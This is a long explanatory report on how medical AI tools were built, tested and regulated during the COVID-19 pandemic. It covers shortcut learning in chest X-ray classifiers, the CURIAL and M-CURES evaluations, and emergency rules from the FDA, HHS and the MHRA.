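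*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026) still calls shortcut learning an open problem. It studies pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A model can learn to recognise the drain, and will then do worst on patients who still need treatment. Most earlier remedies tried to stop the model from using the shortcut, whereas the new method adjusts the scores separately for each group of images, such as those with and without a drain. It beat the alternatives by a wide margin, but a hospital facing a new disease may not know which groups to look for.

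*RoentMod* describes software that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest unchanged. Its developers used it to show that models trained to detect many conditions at once use signs of one condition to predict another, and that adding the edited images to the training data removed this fault. Many commercial AI tools also detect a long list of conditions, so they may have the same fault.

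*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients. It found both in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, had supplied the infected patients' X-rays for the Washington team's second dataset. Even a sound collection can mislead a model when it is combined with images from elsewhere.

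### What carries over to a retrained commercial reader

DeGrave told the Allen School it was safe to assume that clinical use of the models his team studied was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals worry about liability. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anybody used it for patient care. DeGrave's team did not test any approved X-ray readers, so its results are weak evidence against those that are approved.

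The manufacturer of an approved reader has also usually trained it on far more images and had to choose its threshold before the final test. Roberts and colleagues noted that most of the papers they reviewed gave no threshold, an omission that would get a 510(k) application rejected.

A buyer should ask whether the company adapted the reader to the new disease by adding a step that uses its existing findings or by retraining the whole network. With qXR, Qure.ai added a step that combined the existing findings into a COVID-19 score. That step never receives the image, so an arrow or an unusual letter can affect the score only if it first changes one of the findings. If a company instead retrains the whole network on a few hundred new images, the network can learn any of the shortcuts described above.

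Both methods share a weakness. The company has to find infected and uninfected patients quickly and may take them from different places. Suppose the uninfected patients come from a heart hospital, where fluid around the lungs is common. Even a score built only from medical findings could then give that fluid too much weight as evidence against COVID-19. The company's accuracy figures won't reveal the mistake if its test images come from the same hospitals. The original approval won't help either, because the assessors never saw the new data.

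The Washington team suggested, among other things, training models to measure how much disease is visible rather than to predict who is infected. A hospital can apply this when it chooses how to use an AI reader, because radiologists can check such a measurement against the image.

### Quick checks for shortcuts

The fastest check is to ask the manufacturer how many infected and uninfected patients came from each hospital in the training and test data. If some hospitals supplied only one group, the reported accuracy may come partly from differences between the hospitals' X-rays. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in such a project should contribute data from both groups.

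The buyer can then test the tool on its own stored X-rays. Infected and uninfected patients should come from the same hospital, scanners and weeks. Roberts and colleagues also recommend testing on images from before the pandemic, which is a good way to count false alarms. But a hospital should not calculate an AUROC by combining uninfected patients from 2019 with infected ones from 2020, because differences between the two years' images could give the tool a new shortcut.

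The next step is to split the results by scanner, ward and view. For example, a hospital might test a tool on 400 patients when the tool has learned only to recognise images from portable machines, which staff take to the bedside of the sickest patients.

| | Portable machine | Fixed machine | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Infected and flagged | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Uninfected | 60 | 240 | 300 |
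| Uninfected but flagged | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The first two columns show that the tool is useless, because it flags everybody on one machine and nobody on the other. Yet the AUROC in the last column is 0.80, slightly better than the best model at Leeds. A real tool's failure would rarely be this clear-cut, and 20 infected patients are too few for a precise figure, but a large difference between machines would still be obvious. An analyst can split the results this way quickly if the hospital exports the scanner and ward with each score.

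A hospital group with several sites can also train a small model to guess which site an image came from. Such models often succeed. Success shows that the images contain a signal the triage tool could use, but it does not prove that the tool is faulty. The signal becomes a serious concern if infection was much more common at some sites in the training data.

To check whether the tool uses such a signal, staff can black out the lungs on a few hundred images and run it again. If it still ranks infected patients above uninfected ones, it is relying on something other than the lungs. Staff can also cover only the side markers and see whether the scores change. Some commercial products may reject edited images, in which case the manufacturer should run the test while hospital staff watch.

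A test that finds no shortcut is less conclusive than one that does. *Mask of Truth* tested models on medical images with different parts covered and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but in eye photographs the performance figures did not reveal the problem. A saliency map can also highlight the right part of the image when the model is using the wrong feature within it. Janizek warned that a faulty system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, so a vendor's demonstration on ten chosen cases does not count as an adequate test.

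## Hospital-built models tested while the pandemic was under way

While researchers were training faulty X-ray classifiers on public images, some hospital teams were testing their own models. Emergency doctors at the University of California San Diego had a pneumonia model by late March 2020, but the team measured only the doctors' opinions of it. Teams at Oxford and the University of Michigan measured accuracy on thousands of patients at several hospitals, but released most of their results after the waves they had studied.

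| | UC San Diego X-ray model | CURIAL (Oxford) | M-CURES (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mark likely pneumonia on chest X-rays | Predict which emergency patients have COVID-19 | Predict which COVID-19 inpatients will get worse |
| Starting point | A working model, unused for over a year and a half | Oxford patient records up to April 2020 | Michigan patient records from 2015 to 2019 |
| First use or result | In use on March 25, 2020 | Preprint in July 2020 | Paper sent to the BMJ in September 2021 |
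| Journal publication | Late 2020 | December 2020 and March 2022 | February 2022 |
| Did doctors see the output? | Yes | No, the bedside trial hid it | No, the team used stored records |

### Ten days to launch in San Diego

The San Diego model colours the parts of a chest X-ray that are likely to show pneumonia. Doximity, a network for doctors, reported that the model had been sidelined for more than a year and a half before the pandemic. The obstacles were administrative. Albert Hsiao, the radiologist whose laboratory built the model, said in Healthcare IT News' *UC San Diego uses AWS cloud to deploy homegrown AI algorithms* that buying hardware would have required extensive security reviews, and nobody was sure who would deal with equipment failures. Then Amazon Web Services offered free cloud computing, and the hospital had the model running in 10 days. On the first day it received 500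 images and slowed down until the team added servers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How UC San Diego Health, AWS implemented an AI imaging algorithm*.

Beforehand, Hsiao's team had tried the model on only 10 X-rays from medical journals, showing five COVID-19 patients, according to UC San Diego Health's *Artificial Intelligence Enables Rapid COVID-19 Lung Imaging Analysis at UC San Diego* (2020). Before the pandemic, the model had detected ordinary pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.854, a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 72.6%.

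The hospital also limited the risk by running the project as a research study with ethics approval and labelling every coloured image "for investigational use only". Doctors saw the coloured image beside the original, and radiologists' reports still guided care. The hospital stressed that the model detected pneumonia and did not diagnose COVID-19.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's use in the two emergency departments between April 8 and May 9. The model read 1,855 of the 1,960 chest X-rays taken there (a table in the paper gives 1,885). Research assistants, working remotely, asked 45 doctors about 202 of these. The paper reports that 86% of the answers called the tool easy to use, but its table gives 178 of 202, or 88%.

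In 41 answers (20%), the doctor said that the tool had contributed to a decision. That share is lower than the hospital's chief information officer had mentioned earlier (a third of the time) and lower than Hsiao gave in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* (a quarter of patients). Most of the 41 answers concerned tests, treatment plans or the time a patient spent in the department. Only four (2% of all answers) concerned whether to admit the patient or send them home.

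Some doctors ordered a COVID-19 test because of the coloured image, and some of those tests came back positive. In one case the patient had come in for another reason and had no symptoms of COVID-19. These are benefits, but an inaccurate image can influence a doctor as easily as an accurate one. Carlile and colleagues did not measure how often the model was right in COVID-19 patients, or how many people had unnecessary tests because of it.

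The San Diego team could have roughly estimated the model's accuracy by comparing the 1,855 coloured images with the radiologists' reports, which the hospital needed anyway. Radiologists who had seen the colours might have agreed with them too readily, but hiding the colours from a few radiologists would have solved that. In Glasgow, Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues tested a different model on 3,289 X-rays from emergency patients at four sites and found an AUROC of 0.86 for COVID-19. Their paper, *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model*, came out in October 2021, about a year after San Diego's.

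### CURIAL and the problem of the threshold

In the summer of 2020, a swab test typically took 12 to 48 hours, according to the University of Oxford's *New AI test identifies COVID-19 within one hour in emergency departments*. The AI test, CURIAL, uses blood tests and vital signs that hospitals already collect in a patient's first hour. The University of Oxford's *AI test rules out COVID-19 diagnosis within one hour* (2020) reported that CURIAL correctly predicted the infection status of 92.3% of patients during a two-week test at hospitals in Oxford and Banbury. That accuracy figure means little without the share of patients who were infected. The share was 2.3% in CURIAL's later bedside trial, so a tool that classified every patient there as uninfected would have been right 97.7% of the time.

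Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) report the fuller test in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*. They made two simpler versions. CURIAL-Lab uses vital signs, a blood count, kidney and liver tests and a marker of inflammation. CURIAL-Rapide needs only vital signs and the blood count, which a machine in the emergency department can produce in 10 minutes.

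All 114,957 uninfected cases in the training data came from before the pandemic and all 701 infected ones came from the first wave, so the models could have learned a shortcut, as with the X-ray classifiers. The team guarded against this by testing on infected and uninfected patients from the same period. Of the 72,223 test patients, 22,857 attended Oxford's hospitals in the second wave and the rest attended three NHS trusts that had supplied no training data. These are the results for CURIAL-Rapide at the three outside trusts.

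| | Patients | Infected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 83.5% | 63.6% | 11.4% |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 82.2% | 65.4% | 9.6% |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 74.3% | 81.8% | 36.3% |

The models still ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.836 to 0.854 for CURIAL-Rapide and 0.858 to 0.881 for CURIAL-Lab. But the team had set the threshold to catch 90% of infected patients, and it caught 74% to 84%. In Bedfordshire it missed 37 of 144. Soltan and colleagues suggest that Bedfordshire's different laboratory tests may explain its lower figure. Whatever the cause, each trust would have needed to set its own threshold.

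The false alarms would also have been hard to manage. At Portsmouth, CURIAL-Rapide would have flagged about 14,700 patients, or 39% of everyone in the test, and few hospitals could isolate that many. The model was more useful for ruling out infection. At Birmingham, 1.2% of the patients it did not flag were infected, compared with 4.3% of all patients.

### Adding CURIAL to a lateral flow test

On December 23, 2020, Oxford's hospitals began routinely giving emergency admissions a lateral flow test, which uses a swab and needs no laboratory. Soltan and colleagues compared it with CURIAL in 3,207 patients, 355 of them infected. They also tried a combined rule, under which staff would treat a patient as a suspected case if either test was positive. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

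| | Infected patients missed | Uninfected patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral flow test alone | 153 | 5 |
| Lateral flow test or CURIAL-Lab | 51 | 334 |
| Lateral flow test or CURIAL-Rapide | 42 | 573 |

The team calls the combined rule at least as safe as current practice by design. That is true for missed infections, because a second test can only add flags, but not for demand for isolation space, which would have risen from 207 patients to 638 with CURIAL-Lab and to 886 with CURIAL-Rapide. Choosing CURIAL-Rapide over CURIAL-Lab would have caught nine more infections but put about 240 more uninfected people in precautionary areas. A hospital short of side rooms might prefer to wait for laboratory results and use CURIAL-Lab.

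### The bedside trial at the John Radcliffe Hospital

From February 18 to May 10, 2021, the team ran CURIAL-Rapide silently in the John Radcliffe's emergency department, using two bedside blood analysers. The median result came 45 minutes after the patient arrived, compared with 61 minutes for a lateral flow test and 7 hours 37 minutes for PCR. Much of the gain came from the analysers, which produced a blood count 44 minutes after arrival, compared with 76 minutes for the laboratory. Faster blood counts would help patients whether or not a hospital used the AI.

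The trial enrolled 520 patients, but only 436 had a PCR test, and only 10 of them tested positive. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% is seven out of eight infected patients, so the calculation must have left out two of the 10. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 98%.

The comparison with doctors is more informative, and it favours the model less than the paper's summary suggests. The first doctor to see each patient had also recorded whether COVID-19 was likely. Doctors wrongly suspected it in 53 patients, and CURIAL-Rapide correctly cleared 31 of them. Soltan and colleagues present this as a way to reduce pressure on the hospital. But CURIAL-Rapide also wrongly flagged about 52 patients, about 30 of whom the doctors had correctly cleared. Using the model instead of the doctors' judgement would have left the number of people wrongly isolated almost unchanged.

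In the University of Oxford's *AI test screens for Covid-19 26% faster than lateral flow tests*, an emergency consultant said that using CURIAL "ultimately results in fewer hospital acquired infections". The trial could not have shown that, because nobody acted on CURIAL's predictions.

### How M-CURES was tested at 12 centres without sharing records

*Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19* (Kamran, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes M-CURES, a model that predicts whether, within five days of admission, a patient will die or need a ventilator, heated high-flow oxygen or drugs to support blood pressure. The Michigan team had too few COVID-19 patients at first to train the model, so they used 35,040 earlier admissions from a related group, patients who had needed oxygen.

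The team reduced 2,686 items in the patient record to nine, partly by using 100 COVID-19 admissions that it then left out of the test. Some of the nine are obvious, such as age and breathing rate. Others are less obvious, such as the angle of the bed and whether the patient was standing, sitting or lying down for a blood pressure reading. Posture is probably useful because someone who can stand for a reading is not severely ill.

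For the external validation, no patient data left the hospitals. The steps were simple enough for others to copy:

1. Michigan sent each outside team the rules for choosing patients, the definition of deterioration and a description of the nine items.
2. Each team extracted its own data and converted them to a common format. Where records differed, the teams agreed on a substitute, so that a bed angle below 20 degrees, for example, became 15 degrees.
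3. Each team ran the same code on its own computers.
4. Each team sent back only summary statistics.

This avoided long negotiations over data-sharing agreements and left the data with people who knew them well and were less likely to misread a field. The code is public, and Kamran and colleagues' *M-CURES* includes made-up records in the right format, so an analyst can check that the code runs before using real ones.

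M-CURES had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84 in 8,335 admissions at the 12 centres, compared with 0.80 at Michigan. The Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.66 on the same Michigan patients. This was lower than in Michigan's earlier study of the index, perhaps because all these patients already needed oxygen, which makes them harder to rank by risk. M-CURES also had the advantage of being built to predict this outcome.

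The 12 centres had much in common. The draft sent to the journal's reviewers, *Early Identification of Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19 at Risk of Clinical Deterioration* (2021), shows that 10 of them belonged to one organisation, Mass General Brigham. All 12 used Epic's record system. The outcome also meant different things at different centres. High-flow oxygen accounted for 83.5% of the bad outcomes at Michigan but only 29.9% at one outside centre.

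Accuracy may have slipped in the summer of 2020. At two centres the AUROC for June to August was 0.57 and 0.58, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 overall. The summer figures are not much better than guessing. However, the drops were not statistically significant, and some centres had only about 50 admissions in those months. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.73 to 0.83 across the quarters, which does not show these results.

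### What the bed-days estimate means

Kamran and colleagues also estimated how many beds M-CURES could free. They averaged each patient's scores over the first 48 hours and chose a threshold at which at least 95% of the patients labelled low-risk stayed well. At best, the model correctly identified 41.6% of low-risk patients, which could have saved 5.2 bed-days for each one who left early. Another centre could have saved 7.8 bed-days per patient, but fewer patients would have left early.

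The abstract gives only the 7.8 figure, and a manager who multiplied it by 41.6% would expect to save 324 bed-days for every 100 low-risk patients. The correct figure for the centre with the most early discharges is 216. About two patients who later got worse might have left early along with the 42 who stayed well. The estimate also assumes that everyone labelled low-risk could safely leave at 48 hours, but some would have had other reasons to stay.

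Habib and Lo misread the result in the BMJ's own editorial, *Predicting covid-19 outcomes*. They wrote that M-CURES could identify 95% of low-risk patients, but 95% was the share of the model's low-risk labels that were correct. When the M-CURES paper appeared, no hospital had put the model into practice, so its effect on patients was unknown.

### Does careful testing come too late?

A hospital manager could fairly object that only San Diego's model, of these three, helped anyone in the first wave, and the dates support much of this. CURIAL's first results appeared in July 2020, after the first wave. Its first journal paper came out on December 11, just 12 days before lateral flow tests became routine at Oxford. The bedside trial began 16 days before the end of the second wave, as dated by Soltan and colleagues. Results from testing CURIAL and M-CURES at outside hospitals reached journals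 about a year after the last patients in those tests were admitted.

Because the bedside trial started late, only 2.3% of its patients were infected. The team had expected 15%, and at that rate 410 patients would have been enough to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. With so few infections, the trial would have needed about 2,700 patients, and enrolling that many would have taken more than a year at the existing pace.

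The models still had a purpose once rapid tests were available. The lateral flow test missed 43% of infected patients at Oxford, and M-CURES provides information that no swab can. The pandemic also lasted more than one wave, and Habib and Lo wrote in February 2022 that COVID-19 was still overrunning hospital wards. By then, however, vaccines and new treatments had changed the patient population, and neither team had shown how its model performed in vaccinated people.

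Little of the delay came from the testing. Almost seven months passed between the last M-CURES patient and the paper's submission, and the journal took nearly four more to accept it. A hospital that takes part in a test can see its own result without waiting for publication. In the second wave, Oxford's hospitals saw an average of 13 infected emergency patients a day. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 62 such patients, so a team with its data links and code ready could have had a result within a week.

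Such speed depends on work done beforehand. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model* (Gupta, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) drew on a network of 260 British hospitals that enrolled its first patients on February 6, 2020, before the first wave had really begun, and had enrolled almost 75,000 by late August. The team had also specified the possible predictors in advance, which leaves less room to pick whatever happens to work.

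An independent group can also test many models at once. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (2020), Gupta, Marks and colleagues tested 22 models on 411 COVID-19 patients. The highest AUROC was 0.78, which the bedside score NEWS2 matched when predicting deterioration within 24 hours. Oxygen level alone reached 0.76 when predicting deterioration in hospital. A buyer with a test like this already in place could have learned quickly that a new model had to beat a fingertip oxygen reading.

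Before an epidemic, a hospital group can agree on an outcome to predict, preferably one that depends little on local practice, since the M-CURES definition combined high-flow oxygen with much more serious events. It can also write and share the code, sign up partner hospitals, and obtain ethics approval for testing models on routine records. Ideally, the partners would come from more than one organisation and use different record systems. Mass General Brigham's approval number for M-CURES begins with 2012, which suggests that its approval predated the pandemic. These preparations cost money in years without an epidemic. Habib and Lo call such shared infrastructure labour-intensive at the start, and note that hospitals also need specialist data staff to use it.

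Preparation helps some models more than others. Oxford's researchers hoped that their techniques would be useful early in future pandemics, according to Medical Xpress' *New AI test identifies COVID-19 within one hour in emergency departments* (2020). But a model that recognises a new infection has to learn from infected patients, and the versions of CURIAL in the outside tests were trained on 701 of them, collected over the whole first wave. Michigan trained M-CURES, which predicts deterioration, entirely on patients from before the pandemic. A hospital could have a model of that kind ready before the first case and start checking it as soon as infected patients arrive.

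## Emergency rules for medical software in the United States, Britain and the European Union

A hospital without its own model ready for an epidemic has to buy one or use a product it already has for a new purpose, and the manufacturer may need to alter the product for the new disease. The United States, Britain and the European Union all have emergency routes that skip some of the normal review. These routes differ in who reviews the evidence and how long the permission lasts, but none requires a test on the buying hospital's own patients.

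### The FDA's imaging policy of April 2020

On April 23, 2020, the FDA announced that it would not object to certain changes to imaging equipment and image analysis software that it had already cleared or approved. Manufacturers could make these changes without the new 510(k) or other application normally required. The policy took effect immediately and was to last for the public health emergency, according to Mezher (2020), in *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices*. Under this approach, known as enforcement discretion, the manufacturer's legal duty stays the same, but the agency says it does not intend to enforce it.

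The main condition was that the change must not create an "undue risk". *FDA relaxes rules on imaging modifications for COVID-19*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists the FDA's examples for software.

| Changes the FDA would accept | Changes it considered an undue risk |
|---|---|
| Outlining and measuring the lungs | Diagnosing or triaging COVID-19 on the software's word alone |
| Marking findings that occur in COVID-19 and other diseases, such as hazy patches on a CT scan | Distinguishing COVID-19 from other lung diseases |
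| Using measurements to monitor COVID-19 patients and their response to treatment | Predicting the outcome or the response to treatment |

The right-hand column covers most of what a hospital wants from a triage tool, but exactly how much depends on the wording, which accounts report differently. AuntMinnie wrote that the software must not claim to diagnose or triage "on its own". The law firm Manatt, in *Navigating FDA's Wave of Enforcement Discretion Policies*, wrote that staff must not "primarily" rely on it for those purposes. A junior doctor at night makes the decision but may have little to go on except the software's reading. That use might be acceptable under AuntMinnie's wording but probably not under Manatt's, which a cautious hospital would follow.

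If an American company had adapted a cleared reader the way Qure.ai adapted qXR, the FDA's policy would have allowed the software to mark hazy patches. It probably would not have allowed the COVID-19 risk score, because doctors used the score to sort patients by their likelihood of having one particular lung disease. The Mexico City test of qXR suggests that this limit was sensible, since the software was good at marking hazy patches but poor at identifying who had the virus.

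The FDA also made recommendations on validation and labelling. According to Mintz's *FDA Expands Focus for COVID-19 Response* (2020), manufacturers had to validate their changes against FDA-recognised standards, and were also supposed to document each change and label the product so that users could understand it. None of these accounts mentions a minimum number of patients or a minimum accuracy.

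Manufacturers did not have to tell the FDA about a change either. Manatt's lawyers had discussed this with the agency and concluded that it wanted companies to go ahead without notifying it, although they advised checking borderline cases. A hospital therefore could not look up whether its X-ray reader had changed, and the FDA might not have assessed the new version. The hospital had to ask the manufacturer which version the FDA had cleared, what had changed since and how the company had tested the changes.

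The policy covered only products that already had clearance or approval, so it did not help hospitals with their own models. UC San Diego ran its pneumonia model as a research study instead.

### Emergency use authorisations

A manufacturer whose product had no clearance, or whose new use went beyond the policy, could apply for an emergency use authorisation. The FDA reviews these applications by weighing all the available scientific evidence and asking whether the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the American Health Law Association's *Leveraging the FDA's Digital Health Policies for COVID-19 Solutions*. The evidence has to show only that the product may be effective.

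The FDA issued its first emergency authorisation for remote patient monitoring on April 21, 2020, to Philips, for monitors that let hospital staff follow COVID-19 patients from outside the room. Six days later it authorised VitalConnect's VitalPatch, a sensor that detects a change in heart rhythm caused by some drugs, including hydroxychloroquine. In June 2020 the agency withdrew its emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, which largely removed one of the main reasons for using the patch this way.

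The agency also authorised a few prediction algorithms. One, CLEWICU, made by the Israeli company CLEW Medical, predicts respiratory failure and unstable circulation in intensive care patients.

Each authorisation comes with a letter that states the permitted use, patients and conditions. The letter gives a hospital more useful information than the imaging policy did, and the hospital can check its own plans against it. For example, a ward outside intensive care could see that an authorisation for intensive care did not cover it.

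### The January 2021 proposal to make the exceptions permanent

On January 15, 2021, five days before the Trump administration left office, the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published a notice about devices covered by the pandemic policies. The notice permanently exempted seven types of medical glove from 510(k) review. It proposed to do the same for 83 types of Class II device (the middle of the three American risk classes) and one type that the FDA had never classified. In May 2020 Mintz's lawyers had written that the relaxed rules would "probably not" become the new norm.

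The list included software that triages scans, finds abnormalities on chest X-rays, or looks for fractures or possible cancers. It also included the "multivariate vital signs index", a category for products that combine a patient's vital signs into one number. If HHS had adopted the proposal, companies could generally have sold new products of these kinds without the FDA first examining their test results.

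In *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, HHS started with 13 pandemic policies covering 221 types of device and found that 184 of these normally needed 510(k) clearance. It then searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, for reports on each type between November 2010 and November 2020. MAUDE collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths from manufacturers, hospitals and the public.

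HHS found no reports at all for 35 of the 184 types. Another 43 had none after the emergency began, and 32 had a few. The software for triaging scans and for reading chest X-rays was in the group with no reports. HHS concluded that review before sale was no longer necessary to assure the safety and effectiveness of the types it listed.

The department also argued that review was expensive. It cited a 2010 survey in which companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) product from concept to clearance at $31 million, including $24 million for work linked to the FDA. Clearance took an average of 10 months from the first filing. HHS acknowledged that the companies surveyed were probably developing unusually innovative products. But it argued that even if they had exaggerated tenfold, a company would still spend $2.4 million on FDA-related work, and that such costs protect established companies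 from new competitors.

The cost argument deserved an answer, but the safety evidence was very weak, especially for AI. A count of reports means little unless it is known how many hospitals use the product. The FDA authorised the first product in the scan-triage category only in February 2018, so for most of the ten years HHS searched, there was no such product to report on.

An AI reader can also cause harm that does not look like an adverse event. A tool with 91% sensitivity misses nine in every 100 infected patients even when it works as its manufacturer described. Staff who later discover one of these patients have no reason to think the software malfunctioned, and may not connect the case with the software at all.

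HHS presented the pandemic as a chance to compare periods with and without review, but this comparison wasn't possible for image software because the April 2020 policy covered only limited changes to products that the FDA had already cleared or approved. Almost everything on the market had still been through review, so the lack of reports may even count in favour of review. Some reports from 2020 may also have arrived late, since the FDA later asked manufacturers to submit any they had stored because too many employees were absent.

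### Why HHS and the FDA withdrew it

The Biden administration ordered a freeze on pending regulations on January 20. Morgan Lewis' *Biden Administration Halts Proposal to Exempt Some Class II Devices* (2021) called the HHS notice unusual because historically only the FDA had issued notices about its 510(k) requirements. AuntMinnie reported that radiology societies, including the American College of Radiology (ACR), wrote letters opposing the proposed exemptions. ACR (2021) pointed out that HHS had not described how the FDA would assure the safety and effectiveness of the exempted products.

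HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposed exemptions on April 16, 2021, after FDA staff raised problems and dozens of people sent in questions. They explained why in a second notice with the same main title, HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021). They found no evidence that HHS had consulted or even told the FDA before publishing the first notice. They also found that HHS had relied solely on the number of adverse event reports, although such reports provide little evidence of whether a device works.

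HHS had chosen 50 of the device types because the database showed no deaths for them, ignoring reports of injuries and malfunctions. One product code had 73 reports, including 52 of injuries, and HHS had mislabelled it as a catheter. The list included a home ventilator and gave the wrong codes for a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. The list should not have included the unclassified device, because the law HHS relied on allows exemptions only for Class II devices.

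Since 1998, the FDA has used the same four factors to decide whether a Class II device can be exempt from review, and HHS had not considered them. The agency asks whether the device has a history of misleading claims or inherent risks, whether the features that make it safe and effective are well established, and whether likely changes would leave it in the same class. The fourth factor is whether users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or whether changes would not materially increase the risk. AI readers do badly on the fourth factor because a radiologist cannot see that a model has started to rely on the letters at the edge of an X-ray in the way a nurse can see a tear in a glove.

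Some critics overstated what the proposal would have done. AuntMinnie quoted a Twitter user who warned of "unregulated AI", but products exempt from 510(k) review must still meet other requirements, such as manufacturing rules. Exemptions also normally have limits, so a product that differs too much from others of its type still needs review. However, HHS had not discussed any such limits for its list, and meeting the other requirements would not have shown a hospital how many infected patients a reader misses.

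### What happened to altered products after the emergency

The American public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023. FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) gave manufacturers another 180 days to return to the normal rules, in three phases.

1. From May 11, manufacturers that were not already reporting adverse events as the rules require were to start.
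2. By August 9, they were to start reporting corrections and removals of products. Those that wanted to keep selling an altered product also had to register and list it.
3. After November 7, the imaging policy no longer applied. A manufacturer could keep selling an altered product only if the FDA had already accepted its application for review and had not yet decided.

The FDA wrote that this approach would help it "better understand the landscape of devices" covered by its pandemic policies. So three years after the imaging policy began, the agency still did not fully know what was in use.

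Hospitals did not have to stop using altered software on November 7, even if the manufacturer had stopped selling it. Image analysis software would normally count as a reusable product that does not sustain life. For such products, the FDA did not intend to object to continued use if the manufacturer either restored the cleared version, for example by reinstalling earlier software, or supplied new labelling that described the product accurately and stated that it lacked clearance. The FDA set no final date for using a relabelled product.

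The manufacturer was to send the new labelling to the original purchaser and work with that purchaser to reach everyone else concerned. In a hospital, the notice could easily go to the purchasing department and never reach the emergency doctors. Somebody has to know which altered products the hospital has, and listing them at the time of purchase is much easier than searching for them three years later.

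Emergency use authorisations depend on a separate emergency declaration, and the FDA must give notice before ending them. A hospital using one product under the imaging policy and another under an authorisation would therefore have had two expiry dates to track.

### American software that needs no review at all

Software for health professionals falls outside American device law, in an emergency or at any other time, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from a test or monitoring device. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline, and it must support a health professional or make recommendations to one. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical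 Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued in January 2026.

The condition on images rules out X-ray and CT readers such as qXR. A simple score whose calculation is visible, such as NEWS, is much more likely to qualify. It is less clear whether the Epic Deterioration Index qualifies, because its formula is secret and a doctor probably cannot independently review its recommendations.

On March 20, 2020, the FDA said it did not plan to regulate some COVID-19 software, including certain applications that use established guidelines to help health workers triage patients, according to McDermott's *FDA Update*. RAPS's *FDA offers flexibility for changes* quotes another example, which is close to a deterioration score: software that analyses the temperature and heart rate of a patient with COVID-19 and recommends "opportunities for additional monitoring or care".

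The FDA has changed its interpretation of which clinical decision support software counts as a device several times. It published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in 2022. Covington's *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) says the final version added new limitations. A vendor that says its product is not a device should therefore explain in writing how it meets each condition under the current guidance. Even if the vendor is right, this tells the hospital nothing about accuracy, because the FDA has not reviewed the product. Chatbots raise further questions about which software device law covers.

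### Exceptional use authorisations in Britain

In Britain the MHRA can temporarily let a manufacturer supply a device without a UKCA or CE mark if this protects public health. The current rules, in the MHRA's *Exceptional Use Authorisation* (March 2025), require an immediate clinical need and either no marked alternative on the market or a disruption in its supply. The agency typically grants these authorisations only for supply to the NHS, similar public bodies and social care.

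Only the manufacturer or its official representative can apply to the MHRA for permission, so a hospital that wants to use a product for a new disease has to persuade the manufacturer to apply.

The manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence for the intended use, explain which legal requirements the product does not meet and show that the health service wants it. The manufacturer also needs a plan for getting the mark or withdrawing the product when the authorisation ends. A technical assessor and a clinician review the file before a senior official decides. Once the product is authorised, the manufacturer reports monthly on supply, complaints, adverse events and progress towards the mark.

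This review is stricter than the American imaging policy. But one of its questions is whether a marked alternative exists, so a product may be authorised partly because there isn't one. The monthly reports go to the MHRA, and a hospital that wants to see them can require access in its contract.

A product that already has a mark may not need an authorisation. The MHRA's COVID-19 advice, which came up in the Bolton case, required adequate clinical evidence for a new COVID-19 claim, but only the manufacturer's risk assessment for a limited change such as a new clinical setting. The manufacturer may be the only one to have examined a limited change, so the hospital should ask for that assessment.

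The advice set numerical standards for one kind of software, apps that read a lateral flow test from a photograph. For each brand of test an app would read, MHRA wanted at least 100 positive samples, 1,000 negative and 50 void, none of which the developers had used to build the model. The targets were 97% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. MHRA refused to consider apps that claimed to work with all lateral flow tests.

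Even with 100 positive samples, an app that read 97 correctly could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 91% to 99%. Reading a line on a strip is far easier than finding COVID-19 on an X-ray, so the targets would be unrealistic for a triage tool. The sample sizes are more useful, since Oxford's hospitals saw 100 infected emergency patients about every eight days in the second wave.

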